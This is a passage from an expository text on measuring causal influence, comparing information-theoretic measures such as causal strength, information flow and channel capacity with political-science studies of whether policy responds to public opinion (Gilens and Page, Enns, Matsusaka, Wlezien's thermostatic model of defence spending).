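In the earlier example, a town's road budget depended on the winter and on what residents wanted. We can cut the arrow from preference to spending by giving the council a randomly chosen past opinion poll each spring instead of the current one. Residents want "more" in half of all years, so after a harsh winter the council now spends $7 million or $8 million with equal probability, whatever residents want that year. After a mild winter it spends $4 million or $5 million, again with equal probability. The budget that was certain given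 the winter and the residents' wish now has a probability of one half, so the causal strength is log₂ (1 / 0.5), or 1 bit.

Conditional mutual information is only 0.72 bits in this town, because the winter is a good predictor of what residents want. Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength equals conditional mutual information plus a correction for this overlap, which is 0.28 bits here. The correction is zero if the causes are independent, as with the two towns and the pool.

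Their own example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the keenest to have it because they fear infection more. Age therefore affects both the decision to be vaccinated and the chance of infection. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. Causal strength measures how far infection rates, given people's ages and intentions, differ from what they would be under random distribution. This is the effect of breaking the link between wanting the vaccine and getting it, which is close to what we want to know about a population and its government.

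Several arrows can each have zero strength alone but positive strength together. Suppose three councillors each copy the residents' wish, which is "yes" in half the years and "no" in the other half, and the council decides by majority. If we cut one councillor's arrow to the decision, the other two still outvote the random input that replaces it, so each arrow has zero strength on its own. Cutting two arrows gives a strength of 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. Testing councillors one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them mattered. The same problem arises with voters, because almost none of them changes a result alone. Measuring a population's influence therefore requires cutting many arrows at once.

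The opposite can also happen. Suppose fifty towns each copy a single national wish, which is equally likely to be either of two options. The fifty arrows then have a joint causal strength of 50 bits, but the wish has an entropy of only 1 bit, so nobody can use it to choose among more than two outcomes. The causal strength of a set of arrows therefore doesn't measure how finely people control outcomes.

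### Objections to information flow, and an alternative

Janzing and colleagues argue that information flow breaks their postulates, whether or not we hold other causes fixed. With nothing fixed, Easton's flow to the pool is 0 bits. But the records don't fit a graph without Easton's arrow, so the zero violates P0.

Holding Weston fixed solves that problem but violates locality. Suppose the towns now agree in 90 per cent of rounds because one tends to follow the other. If Weston follows Easton, fixing Weston's wish leaves Easton's as variable as before, and Easton's flow to the pool is 1 bit. If Easton follows Weston, fixing Weston's wish leaves little variation in Easton's, and the flow is 0.47 bits. The flow differs even though the county's rule and the records are the same in both cases, whereas causal strength is 1 bit in both.

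The lower flow reflects how often Easton would still depart from Weston. But it mixes how the county responds to Easton with how Easton forms its opinions, and researchers studying government usually need to separate the two.

If Easton copies Weston perfectly, the flow with Weston fixed falls to zero. The same difficulty affects Ay and Polani's example of two series that copy each other. They report a flow of 1 bit, using a formula that fixes the entire past of the receiving series. That is right for the first step, but after that the public's latest wish copies an earlier law, which the formula fixes, so the wish can't vary and the formula gives 0. The flow from one year's wish to the next year's law, with nothing else fixed, is still 1 bit.

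Janzing and colleagues say measures that violate the postulates may still be appropriate, and that the right choice may depend heavily on the purpose. For example, locality is a reasonable requirement for studying how a council responds to its residents, but less reasonable if the concern is that someone else is shaping what residents want.

Ay also came to doubt the earlier measure because an intervention disturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the flow in the undisturbed system. The flows from several causes also need not add up to the total. His alternative, based on an idea from 2003, involves no intervention. It groups together values of a cause that always have the same effect, whatever the values of the other causes, and then conditions on the group instead of the exact value. The parks council ignores tenants' wishes, so they all fall into one group. Tenants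 then get 0 bits and homeowners get 1 bit, which add up to the full mutual information. Ay reports that the measure has the properties that Janzing and colleagues proposed, though so far it covers only networks with several inputs and one output.

Ay's method works well when the decision-maker ignores a group completely, but it doesn't help if both groups count a little. Under the constitution with the coin toss, either chamber's position can affect the outcome, so the method groups nothing together and reduces to ordinary conditional mutual information. It assigns each chamber 0 bits given the other, while causal strength assigns each 0.42 bits.

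### Present wishes and possible wishes

Most of these results depend on how often people actually hold each wish. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, argue for measuring potential influence instead. They imagine a city with very few smokers, where smoking inevitably causes lung cancer. If 1 per cent of people smoke and nobody else gets the disease, smoking and cancer have only 0.08 bits of mutual information. The channel capacity is 1 bit:

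capacity = max I(X; Y), over all distributions of X

Gao and colleagues work on genes, where a state that is rare in one set of data may be biologically important, or common under other conditions. They propose five axioms for potential influence, all of which capacity satisfies. Potential influence should be zero only if the cause makes no difference. It should not grow as the effect passes through further steps, and the influences of separate, parallel systems should add up. It should depend only on the range of outcome distributions that the cause can produce, and never fall when that range widens. It should reach its maximum when the cause can bring about every possible outcome.

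*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) instead gives every combination of the causes equal probability, then separates out the synergistic part. For the swimming pool, the two towns have 1 bit together and neither has any alone. This result depends only on the mechanism, not on what the towns usually want. But Gao and colleagues point out that with equal probabilities, the result depends on how many values we list. For the council limited to budgets between $4 million and $9 million, extending the list of wishes from 16 to 1,000 cut the specificity from 2 bits to 0.08. The capacity is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, with either list, because the council has six possible budgets.

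That stability is an advantage, but it also means that capacity can miss unmet preferences. The figure of 2.58 bits assumes that residents spread their wishes evenly over the six budgets, and it stays the same even if nearly everyone comes to want more than the cap allows. Using capacity doesn't solve the exclusive-or problem either. When Weston is evenly split, Easton's capacity is zero, because no pattern of wishes in Easton changes how often the county builds.

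Besides the sparse data on rare values, the argument for factual influence is that it describes the dependence produced by changes in the cause that are often observed. Even Gao and colleagues' measure of potential influence depends partly on past data when a cause can take any numerical value. Capacity can then be infinite unless we limit how extreme the values may be, and they take that limit from the observed data.

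Averaging over years can also hide large effects that occur rarely. If residents protest in one year out of a hundred, and the council reverses a policy only in that year, the mutual information is 0.08 bits, as it was for smoking. Schamberg and Coleman propose a measure that gives a separate value for each history, so rare events with large effects stand out. In this example, the relative entropy between what happens after a protest and what happens on average is 6.6 bits.

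### Causal information gain

Another recent measure counts from a different baseline. Simoes and colleagues define causal entropy as the average uncertainty that remains about an outcome after we set its cause. We have to choose how often to set each value. Causal information gain is the resulting drop in uncertainty:

gain = H(Y) − Σ p′(x) H(Y | do(X = x))

H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome before anyone intervenes, and p′ is the distribution we choose. This measure compares outcomes under intervention with outcomes before it, whereas information flow compares outcomes under different interventions.

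That makes a large difference when the causes are correlated. In the state whose chambers always agree, shutdowns never happen, so their entropy is zero. If we set the lower chamber by intervention, voters still control the upper one, so a shutdown has probability one half and its entropy rises to one bit. The lower chamber's causal information gain is therefore −1 bit. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, prove that the gain can be negative, unlike mutual information.

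They also prove that the gain can be larger for a more distant effect. Suppose two parties each win half of all elections. If the first wins, one of two equally likely candidates becomes mayor, and both would build a bypass. If the second wins, a third candidate becomes mayor and doesn't build it. Making the first party win reduces uncertainty about the mayor from 1.5 bits to 1, a gain of half a bit, and uncertainty about the bypass from 1 bit to 0, a gain of 1 bit. The larger gain for the bypass seems right if control means being able to guarantee a result, but it conflicts with the axiom of Gao and colleagues that influence should not grow along a chain.

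For preferences, a more serious problem is that the gain can be zero when the cause has a large effect. Suppose residents have always opposed a bypass, and their council has a 20 per cent chance of building one. If they came to support it, the chance would be 80 per cent. The outcome has 0.72 bits of uncertainty in both cases, so the gain from setting residents' preference to "support" is zero, even though the average causal effect is 60 percentage points.

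The table below gives the influence of one group or chamber in four of the networks. Where the two groups always agree, it is because they share a source, such as a radio station or the voters. The average causal effect is a change in probability, and the other measures are in bits.

| Measure | Pool, towns independent | Pool, towns always agree | Parks, homeowners | Tax law with coin toss, lower chamber |
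|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional mutual information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow, nothing else fixed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Information flow, other group fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Causal strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Causal information gain | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.19 |

Only causal strength and information flow with the other group fixed are above zero in every case. These two measures also require the most from the analyst.

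### What each measure needs to know

Mutual information, conditional mutual information and transfer entropy need only records of what happened, which explains why they are popular and why they fail here. The average causal effect needs the mean outcome under two settings of the cause. Information flow with nothing else fixed needs the full distribution of outcomes under every setting, and how often each setting occurs. Causal information gain uses a chosen distribution of interventions instead of these frequencies, and also needs the outcome's original entropy. Capacity doesn't depend on how often people hold each wish, but calculating it requires the outcome's response to every wish, including rare ones. An analyst can get these responses from an experiment, or from records if the causal graph is known and the data cover enough cases.

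Information flow with other variables fixed also requires knowing how the causes affect one another. Causal strength doesn't, because of locality, but it requires a record of every direct cause of the outcome and how often each combination of causes occurs. It also requires knowing how the outcome responds to every combination that the cut could produce, including ones that have never occurred. Janzing and colleagues assume that this is known, and acknowledge that no amount of observation can reveal it, even to someone who has the right graph. For example, when the two towns always agree, nobody has seen what the county does if only one wants a pool. The average causal effect has the same gap in that case, because setting Easton's wish by intervention would produce disagreements that have never occurred.

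*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures this missing knowledge as the number of extra bits needed to specify what would happen under interventions once we know what happens without them. In a network of four yes-or-no variables, such as the voters, the two chambers and the law, setting just one variable at a time already adds eight distributions to the observed one. The two constitutions have the same observed distribution, so specifying which is in force takes at least one extra bit.

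Applied work has to fill the gap with assumptions. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) applies causal strength to social surveys and averages each arrow's strength over a weighted set of models, so that the result doesn't depend on a single model. This is a sensible way to handle model uncertainty, but where respondents never hold a certain combination of views, the average will mostly reflect the assumptions about that combination built into the models.

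Disagreements between groups are therefore more informative than long periods of consensus. A century in which both chambers wanted the same tax law would not help distinguish the two constitutions. If the chambers then disagreed five times and the law followed the lower chamber every time, the coin-toss constitution would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of producing that result.

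## 1,779 American policy questions: responsiveness and congruence

The political scientist Martin Gilens compiled the best-known record of what different groups of Americans wanted and what their government then did. The groups rarely disagreed by much, and political scientists have argued for two decades over whether the record can show whose preferences influenced policy.

Gilens gathered 1,779 questions from national surveys held between 1981 and 2002. Each asked whether people favoured a particular change in policy, such as giving the president a line-item veto or building a fence along the whole Mexican border. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) describes how, for each question, Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. (Someone at the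 90th percentile has a higher income than 90 per cent of people.) He then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

### What the slope and the intercept mean

Political scientists usually relate opinion to outcomes with a straight line:

Policy = α + β Preferences + e

The slope, β, is responsiveness, the difference in policy that goes with a one-unit difference in preferences. The intercept, α, is the level of policy where preferences are zero, and e covers everything else that affects policy. If policy and preferences have the same units, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean that people get exactly what they want. With a slope of 1 and a positive intercept, they get more of the policy than they want, by the same amount everywhere.

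Gilens's outcomes are all "yes" or "no", so he used logistic regression, which predicts the odds that the government adopts a policy. His slopes were 0.31 for the 10th percentile and 0.49 for the 90th. With these slopes, a rise in support from 20 to 80 per cent at the 10th percentile makes the odds of adoption about 2.4 times as high, and the same rise at the 90th makes them about 3.9 times as high.

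Neither α nor β alone shows how often people get what they want. Suppose five districts each have a council that sets the bus fare and decides whether to ban smoking in restaurants:

| District | Fare the median resident wants | Fare the council sets | Residents who want a smoking ban | Council's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $3.00 | 55% | Ban |
| 2 | $1.50 | $3.50 | 60% | Ban |
| 3 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 65% | Ban |
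| 4 | $2.50 | $4.50 | 70% | Ban |
| 5 | $3.00 | $5.00 | 75% | Ban |

For fares, the slope is 1, which is perfect responsiveness, but every council charges $2 more than its residents want, so none is congruent. For smoking, every council does what the majority wants, so congruence is 100 per cent. But the slope is 0, because the councils do the same thing whether 55 or 75 per cent of residents want a ban.

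Measures in bits don't detect the overcharging either. The fares provide 2.3 bits of information about what residents want, and they would provide just as much if the councils charged the most where residents wanted to pay the least.

Matsusaka (2025), in *"Congruence" and "Responsiveness" in the Study of Representation*, argues that the two measures have no logical connection. In one of his examples, two governments both start with a minimum wage of $11. Under the first, the wage citizens want rises from $10 to $11, and the government does nothing. Its slope is 0, but its citizens now have exactly the minimum wage they want. Under the second, the wage citizens want rises from $8 to $9, and the government raises the minimum wage to $12. Its slope is 1, but its minimum wage is still $3 higher than its citizens want.

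Matsusaka concludes that the slope is a poor measure of representation, by which he means how closely officials do what their constituents want. That seems right, but the slope is more relevant than congruence to how much outcomes would change if people wanted something different. Confounding can still distort the slope. For example, expensive fuel might raise both bus fares and the fares that residents expect to pay.

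### How often majorities get what they want

Matsusaka also tested whether the two measures go together in practice, using 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws in ten states. Opponents of each law had collected enough signatures to force a referendum, so he could compare each legislator's vote with the district's vote on the same law. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 per cent of the time. The overall slope was 1.08, so each extra percentage point of support in a district went with a 1.08-point higher chance that its legislator voted yes.

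When he calculated both measures separately for each law and each chamber, the slopes explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in congruence. In 2003, every vote in California's senate on one of these laws was congruent, and the slope was 3.93. On an insurance law in 1999, only 39 per cent of the senate's votes were congruent, but the slope was higher, at 4.71. This can happen if most districts oppose a law but only the legislators from the most hostile districts vote against it.

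The 66 per cent comes from laws that had passed and then provoked a challenge, so Matsusaka, in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, treats it as a likely lower bound for laws in general. He also found that when a legislator's ideology conflicted with the majority in the district, the legislator followed the ideology 72 per cent of the time. Much of the congruence may therefore come from voters electing people who already agree with them. Voters have real influence this way, but if they changed their minds about one law halfway through a term, their legislator might not follow.

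State policies match majority opinion less often. *Popular Control of Public Policy* (Matsusaka 2010) compared ten policies, such as the death penalty, with public opinion in all 50 states. In 59 per cent of the 500 cases, the state had the policy that most of its citizens wanted, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips examined 39 state policies in 2012. They found that states were considerably more likely to have a policy when more of the public supported it, but state policies matched the majority's wishes only about half the time. Both can be true if, for example, states adopt a policy only when support exceeds 70 per cent. Opinion then matters a great deal, but every state where support is between 50 and 70 per cent goes against its majority.

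### Do middle-income Americans count?

Gilens's 0.31 and 0.49 suggest that the government responds more to people with higher incomes, but he thought that they understated the difference. Support at the 90th percentile has a correlation of 0.84 with support at the 10th, and of 0.94 with support at the 50th. (A correlation of 0.94 means that support in the two groups rises and falls almost in step from one policy to the next. A podcast summary by Strength In Numbers (2026) wrongly describes it as agreement on 94 per cent of policies.) Because the groups' preferences are so closely correlated, a group with no influence can still have a positive slope, like the tenants who usually agreed with homeowners.

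Gilens therefore looked only at policies where support in the two groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the 10th and 90th percentiles, this left 723 policies. The slope was now 0.02 for the 10th percentile and 0.46 for the 90th. He got a similar result when he compared middle-income people with those at the 90th percentile, whom he called the affluent. He concluded that policy was "virtually unrelated" to what low- and middle-income Americans wanted when they disagreed with the affluent.

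In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page put support at the 50th income percentile, support at the 90th and the positions of interest groups into one regression. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) reprints the results. On its own, support at the 50th percentile had a coefficient of 0.64. With the other two included, this fell to 0.03, while the coefficients were 0.76 for support at the 90th percentile and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence, and news organisations reported that the United States was an oligarchy.

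"Oligarchy" is a strange word for rule by people at the 90th percentile of income. Enns puts their household income at about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Their opinions also can't stand in for those of the very rich. In a survey of multimillionaires around Chicago, Enns found a correlation of only 0.67 between the multimillionaires' support for policies and the general public's. The regression explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, less than one would expect if the groups it covers dominated policy.

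Bashir's main objection was that the method could easily miss real influence. He simulated data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of 0.41, and the method put it close to zero more than 20 per cent of the time. Gilens replied that two errors in the simulation had produced this result. Bashir had turned a continuous outcome into "yes" or "no", which reduced the coefficient to 0.30. He had then kept only the roughly 5 per cent of simulated datasets in which each group's separate relationship with policy resembled the real one, and in these the coefficient averaged 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, the method put the coefficient close to zero in only 0.7 per cent of datasets.

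Gilens's argument is stronger than Bashir's. A high correlation between two causes makes estimates of their effects less precise but doesn't bias them, and Bashir's selection had favoured datasets in which average citizens appeared to have little influence.

Bashir's simpler evidence is harder to dismiss. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people took opposite sides on 185 policies, and the middle-income majority got its way on 47 per cent of them. This contradicts Gilens and Page's statement that average citizens generally lose such disagreements.

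But this measures congruence and is weak evidence of influence. The government made only 588 of the 1,779 proposed changes, and when the groups disagreed, the middle was more likely to oppose change. If the middle opposed 60 per cent of the disputed changes, and the government ignored both groups and made a third of the changes at random, the middle would still get its way 53 per cent of the time.

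Enns has argued since 2015 that middle-income people do about as well as the affluent because both groups tend to rank policies in the same order. Enns calls this coincidental representation. Suppose 72 per cent of the middle-income group and 60 per cent of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52 and 40 per cent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but a government that followed either group would start with schools.

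Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, accepts that ordinary citizens often get what they want, but because they agree with another group rather than because they influence policy. He also thinks they get it too seldom to be satisfied with government policy. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that he had never claimed they were consistently satisfied. Gilens's first point matters more for measuring influence, since a group that wins only because another group shares its preferences has no influence over the outcome.

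### How choosing disagreements can hide influence

In May 2026, Enns showed that Gilens's focus on disagreements could produce a slope near zero even for a group with real influence. An invented example shows how. Each row of this table represents an equal number of policies:

| | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Policies adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent more in favour | 20% | 40% | 30% |
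| Affluent more in favour | 40% | 60% | 36% |
| Affluent more in favour | 60% | 80% | 42% |
| Poor more in favour | 40% | 20% | 14% |
| Poor more in favour | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Poor more in favour | 80% | 60% | 26% |

Both groups have the same influence here, since one extra point of support from either raises the adoption rate by 0.15 points. But policies that the affluent prefer also start with an adoption rate 16 points higher for some other reason, such as support from business.

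Within the top three rows, and within the bottom three, adoption rises by 6 points for every 20 points of support, so the slope is 0.3 for both the poor and the affluent. This is twice each group's own influence, because the other group's support rises at the same time. But if we fit one line per group to all six rows, the slope is 0 for the poor and 0.44 for the affluent.

The poor's slope disappears because they generally support the policies with the head start less. As their support rises, fewer policies have the head start, and this cancels out the effect of their support. The affluent generally support those policies more, so the head start makes their slope steeper. The disappearance of the poor's slope is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears or reverses when we combine the parts.

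In the real data, the government was also more likely to adopt a policy that the affluent liked more than the poor did, even at the same level of support. Enns simulated 1,000 datasets with this difference in adoption rates and with equal influence for both groups. On these datasets, Gilens's method gave typical slopes of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as his original results.

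Enns then added a term for the head start to the regression on Gilens's actual data, and the slopes became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He also discarded policies until both parts of the data covered the same range of support in equal numbers, which gave slopes of 0.44 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. Other researchers had used the same kind of selection to conclude that policy did not respond to women's wishes, or even went against them. Enns found that those results disappeared after similar corrections.

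However, the invented table also fits a very different account of who has influence:

Adoption rate = 13 + 0.55 × affluent support − 0.25 × poor support

This formula gives the right adoption rate for all six rows without any head start. But under it, the affluent have a large influence, and support from the poor makes a policy less likely to pass. Nobody could tell from the table which account was true. In the real data, the gap between the groups varies from policy to policy, which helps a little, but the head start is still hard to interpret.

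In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income…"?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed, since policies that the affluent prefer are still more likely to pass. Enns replied that politicians don't know the gaps in support between income groups and would have little reason to act on them. He also doubts that the higher chance of passing is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Giving that cut a better chance of passing because more of the affluent supported it would have gone against the wishes of the other 83 per cent of them.

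Enns's explanation is more plausible than one in which politicians react against the poor. The political scientist Robert Erikson had suggested earlier that policies favoured by people on lower incomes might face a harder political environment, with organised interests against them. The political theorist Terry Bouricius raised another possibility in a comment on the journal's page for Enns's article. Nearly all members of Congress are in the top 10 per cent of earners, so they may share the preferences of the affluent without responding to them. As of June 2026, neither Gilens nor Page had replied there. All these explanations depend on causes that Gilens's data don't cover.

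Enns does not claim that the poor have influence. In another simulation, where only the affluent affected policy, the slopes after he balanced the data were 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When only the poor affected policy, both slopes were 0.31. So his work removes a well-known piece of evidence that the government ignores the poor, without providing evidence that it listens to them.

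### Why the data can't divide influence

Gilens and Page put both groups into one regression, which seems to avoid the problem of selecting disagreements. But the two groups' support has a correlation of 0.94, so only 12 per cent of the variation in the middle's support is separate from variation in the affluent's (1 − 0.94²). That might be enough if the surveys were perfectly accurate, since 1,779 policies would provide about as much information as 200 policies on which the two groups' views were unrelated. But survey errors can easily be as large as the small differences between these groups.

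Some errors affect both groups. For example, a leading question may raise support among both rich and middle-income people, which makes their preferences look more similar than they are. Gilens and Page estimated that shared errors accounted for 17 per cent of the covariance between the groups' measured preferences. Removing this lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78 and raised the unshared variation from 12 to 39 per cent. More than two-thirds of the unshared variation used to estimate their coefficient of 0.03 therefore came from the correction.

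Without the correction for shared error, the regression gave results that Gilens and Page considered implausible. With it, the results depend heavily on how much shared error they assumed. The true amount is unknown, but Enns thinks they almost certainly overestimated it.

Causal strength worked well for groups that usually agree, but calculating it here requires information we don't have. For middle-income people, we would need to know what the government would do if it received a randomly chosen past poll of their views alongside the current views of the affluent. Suppose support in each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points. Views paired at random in this way would differ by more than 30 points about 29 per cent of the time. The two groups' actual views have a correlation of 0.94, so gaps that large almost never occur, and we can't learn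 from the records how the government would respond to them.

We would also need data on every other direct cause of policy, including what legislators and the very rich wanted. Researchers can create some of the missing disagreements by experimenting on legislators, but Gilens could only record disagreements that occurred.

### The public as a whole

We can ask how far policy depends on the public as a whole without dividing influence between income groups. In the invented table, if support rises by one point in both groups, the adoption rate rises by 0.3 points under either account. The accounts differ only in how much of that rise is due to each group.

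Enns therefore ran a regression that included the general public's support and the positions of 43 interest groups. The public's views are almost uncorrelated with those of business groups (−0.07) and only weakly correlated with those of mass-membership groups such as unions (0.13), so the regression can separate them. With each variable scaled from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups.

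A coefficient of 3.11 means that the odds of adoption are about 22 times as high for the most popular policy in the data as for the least popular one, if interest groups take the same positions on both. For business groups, the equivalent figure is about 11. The difference between the two coefficients isn't statistically significant. Its size also depends on the endpoints of the two scales, because adding one extremely unpopular policy would stretch the public's scale and change its coefficient.

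This is much better evidence of a link between opinion and policy than any of the comparisons between income groups, but it doesn't establish how much the public causally influences policy. The 1,779 questions are not independent. Bashir notes that at least nine of them concern the North American Free Trade Agreement, so a single decision counts at least nine times. Pollsters also tend to ask about proposals that politicians are already discussing, so the data can't show who decides which proposals are discussed. Politicians can also change what the public wants. A president who tours the country to promote a tax cut may raise both public support for it and its chances in Congress.

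## Defence spending: opinion and policy that respond to each other

After Congress raises the defence budget, fewer people will say in the next poll that it is too low, even if nobody has changed their mind about how large it should be. Opinion and policy therefore affect each other, and someone who studies the effect in only one direction can badly misjudge how much influence the public has.

### The public as a thermostat

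A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off once the room reaches it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that the public sends politicians a signal of this kind. He called the level of policy that the public prefers P* and the actual level P. The public's relative preference, R, is the difference:

R = P* − P

Pollsters measure R rather than P* because few people could name the right sum for national defence, but most can say whether the country is spending too little, too much or about the right amount. Wlezien subtracted the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little" and called the result net support.

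To test the idea on data, Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, used two equations, which look like this with slightly simplified symbols:

Rₜ = a + β₁Pₜ + β₂Wₜ + eₜ

ΔPₜ = c + γRₜ₋₁ + δZₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The first equation describes the public. W is a factor, such as a military threat, that changes the level of spending people prefer. If the public behaves like a thermostat, β₁ is negative, because higher spending reduces the demand for more. If β₁ is zero, people aren't reacting to spending, and if it is positive, higher spending makes them want more. A positive β₂ means W raises the preferred level.

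The second equation describes how the government responds to public opinion. ΔP is the change in policy since the year before, and Z covers other influences, such as the party in power. If γ is positive, spending tends to rise after people ask for more. If γ is zero, spending doesn't follow their requests, and if it is negative, spending moves against them. R comes from the previous year because that is when politicians settle most of the budget. a and c are constants, and e and u cover everything else.

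### The effect depends on how long we wait

Suppose people come to want $10 billion more for defence, and each year Congress closes half of the remaining gap:

| Years since the change | Rise in spending ($ billion) | Demand still unmet ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.25 |

The average causal effect of this change in preferences is $5 billion after one year and $8.75 billion after three, and it approaches $10 billion in the long run. The effect would also approach $10 billion under a slower Congress that closed a tenth of the gap each year. But after four years, the period Gilens allowed for a policy change, the faster Congress would have made 94 per cent of the change people wanted and the slower one 34 per cent. An estimate of influence therefore needs a time horizon.

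The effect on spending also depends on how long people hold the new preference. If they return to their old one after a year, spending falls from $5 billion above its starting point to $2.5 billion above it, and then to $1.25 billion.

Setting R instead of P* gives a different answer. If people asked for $10 billion more every year, whatever Congress had already done, spending would rise by $5 billion a year without limit. This could happen if the public never noticed budgets and politicians trusted the polls. By the third year, spending would be higher than people wanted, but the polls would still show demand for more. We need to intervene on P* and let R respond to find out what would happen if a population wanted something different.

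### Estimates from the Cold War and after

Wlezien tested whether public opinion responded to changes in American defence budgets from 1977 to 1991. He took most of his opinion data from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. To track changes in the preferred level of spending, he used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it.

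When Congress raised defence appropriations by 1 per cent after inflation, net support for more spending fell by 2.7 points (standard error 0.41). (Appropriations are the sums Congress authorises, which agencies may spend later.) A one-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union raised net support by 0.66 points that year and another 0.60 the next. The estimate for appropriations fell only to 2.46 when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, which is a strong result for only 15 yearly observations.

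His estimates also imply that the preferred level kept rising. With a flat budget and unchanged feelings about the Soviet Union, net support would have grown by 11.5 points a year. The budget had to grow by about 4.3 per cent a year to keep net support steady (11.53 / 2.70).

People reacted less to social spending. Of the five programmes, welfare was the only one for which public support responded reliably to the programme's own budget. But net support for all five fell by 0.18 points for each 1 per cent rise in total social appropriations, a fifteenth of the figure for defence. Wlezien's explanation is that people hear that a president has cut "social programs" but not what happened to each one.

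The results also depend on when the polls were taken. Most of the reaction to a defence budget found in March surveys had already appeared the previous December. Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett had earlier averaged all the polls in each year and found no feedback. Wlezien pointed out that such an average mixes opinions from before the budget decision with reactions to it, which hides feedback and exaggerates how closely policy follows opinion.

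Soroka and Wlezien later used actual spending instead of appropriations so that they could compare countries. For the United States, their estimates run to 2002:

| Spending area | Change in net support after a $10 billion rise (points) |
|---|---|
| Health | −1.4 |
| Defence | −2.1 |
| Education | −4.0 |
| Welfare | −7.7 |
| Cities | −11.9 |
| Environment | −16.7 |

Measuring the slopes in dollars makes the public look more responsive to changes in small programmes. Ten billion dollars was about 3 per cent of defence spending but a far larger share of spending on the environment, so the eightfold difference in slopes does not mean that Americans watch the environment budget eight times as closely as the defence budget.

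In Britain, a £1 billion rise in spending, at 1987 prices, reduced net support by about 15 points for defence, 5.6 for education and 4.0 for health. Soroka and Wlezien expected people to react most in Britain, less in the United States and least in Canada, because it is harder to tell what "the government" is doing when national and regional governments share responsibility. *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* (Wlezien and Soroka 2010) examined Canadian welfare policy for this reason. *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link* (Wlezien and Soroka 2012) extended the comparison to total spending in 17 countries and found that the thermostatic model held up well, although political institutions affected the links between opinion and policy.

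### From budgets to laws

In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995) studied how policy responds to changes in public opinion, which they call "dynamic representation". They combined answers on many issues into one liberal-to-conservative index of opinion and compared it with the actions of the House of Representatives, the Senate, the president and the Supreme Court. Policy responded in all four, though to different degrees and in different ways.

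They distinguished two routes from opinion to policy. Voters can elect different politicians, who then make different policy, or politicians already in office can see that opinion has moved and adjust before the next election. Erikson (2012), in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level*, reports that both routes helped explain how liberal or conservative new laws were.

The second equation holds the party in power constant, so γ leaves out any influence people have by changing that party. It is a path-specific effect, and it could be close to zero for a population that mostly gets its way through elections. Adding the coefficient for party isn't enough to fix this, because we would also need to know how much the change in opinion altered the election result.

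Erikson estimates that a one-point shift in the index towards liberal policy eventually produces about three additional major liberal laws. This is a large effect, since the average two-year Congress passes about five more major liberal laws than conservative ones, but it is slow. Erikson's clearest comparison matches the laws of each presidential term with opinion in the term before, so that laws from George W. Bush's first term go with opinion from Bill Clinton's second. Opinion responded to policy here too, with the public becoming more conservative after Congress passed liberal laws and more liberal after it passed conservative ones.

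### How close tracking can hide influence

Imagine two governments whose publics each change their preferred defence budget every year, raising or lowering it by $10 billion at random. Both governments try to spend exactly what people want, and both miss by $1 billion in one direction or the other. The slow government works from last year's preferences, while the quick one anticipates the change and adjusts its budget before the polls are taken. Estimates of the preferred budget based on those polls are off by $3 billion in either direction.

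An analyst compares each year's demand for more spending with the next year's change in the budget. The correlation is 0.95 for the slow government and only 0.03 for the quick one, although people under the quick government get what they want a year sooner. The quick government leaves a gap of only $1 billion between policy and preferences, which is too small to detect given the polling error. Transfer entropy had a similar fault. If the analyst could observe preferred spending, P*, directly, its yearly changes would have a correlation of 0.99 with changes in the quick government's budget.

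Wlezien applied the same reasoning in reverse to social spending. Net support drifted down in the 1970s and up in the 1980s. It would not have swung so far if politicians had responded only to the public, so he concluded that policy followed preferences only in part. Wide swings in R are fairly good evidence that policy is lagging behind preferences. A flat R is much harder to interpret, since it could also come from a public that pays no attention and whose wishes never change.

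### When leaders move opinion first

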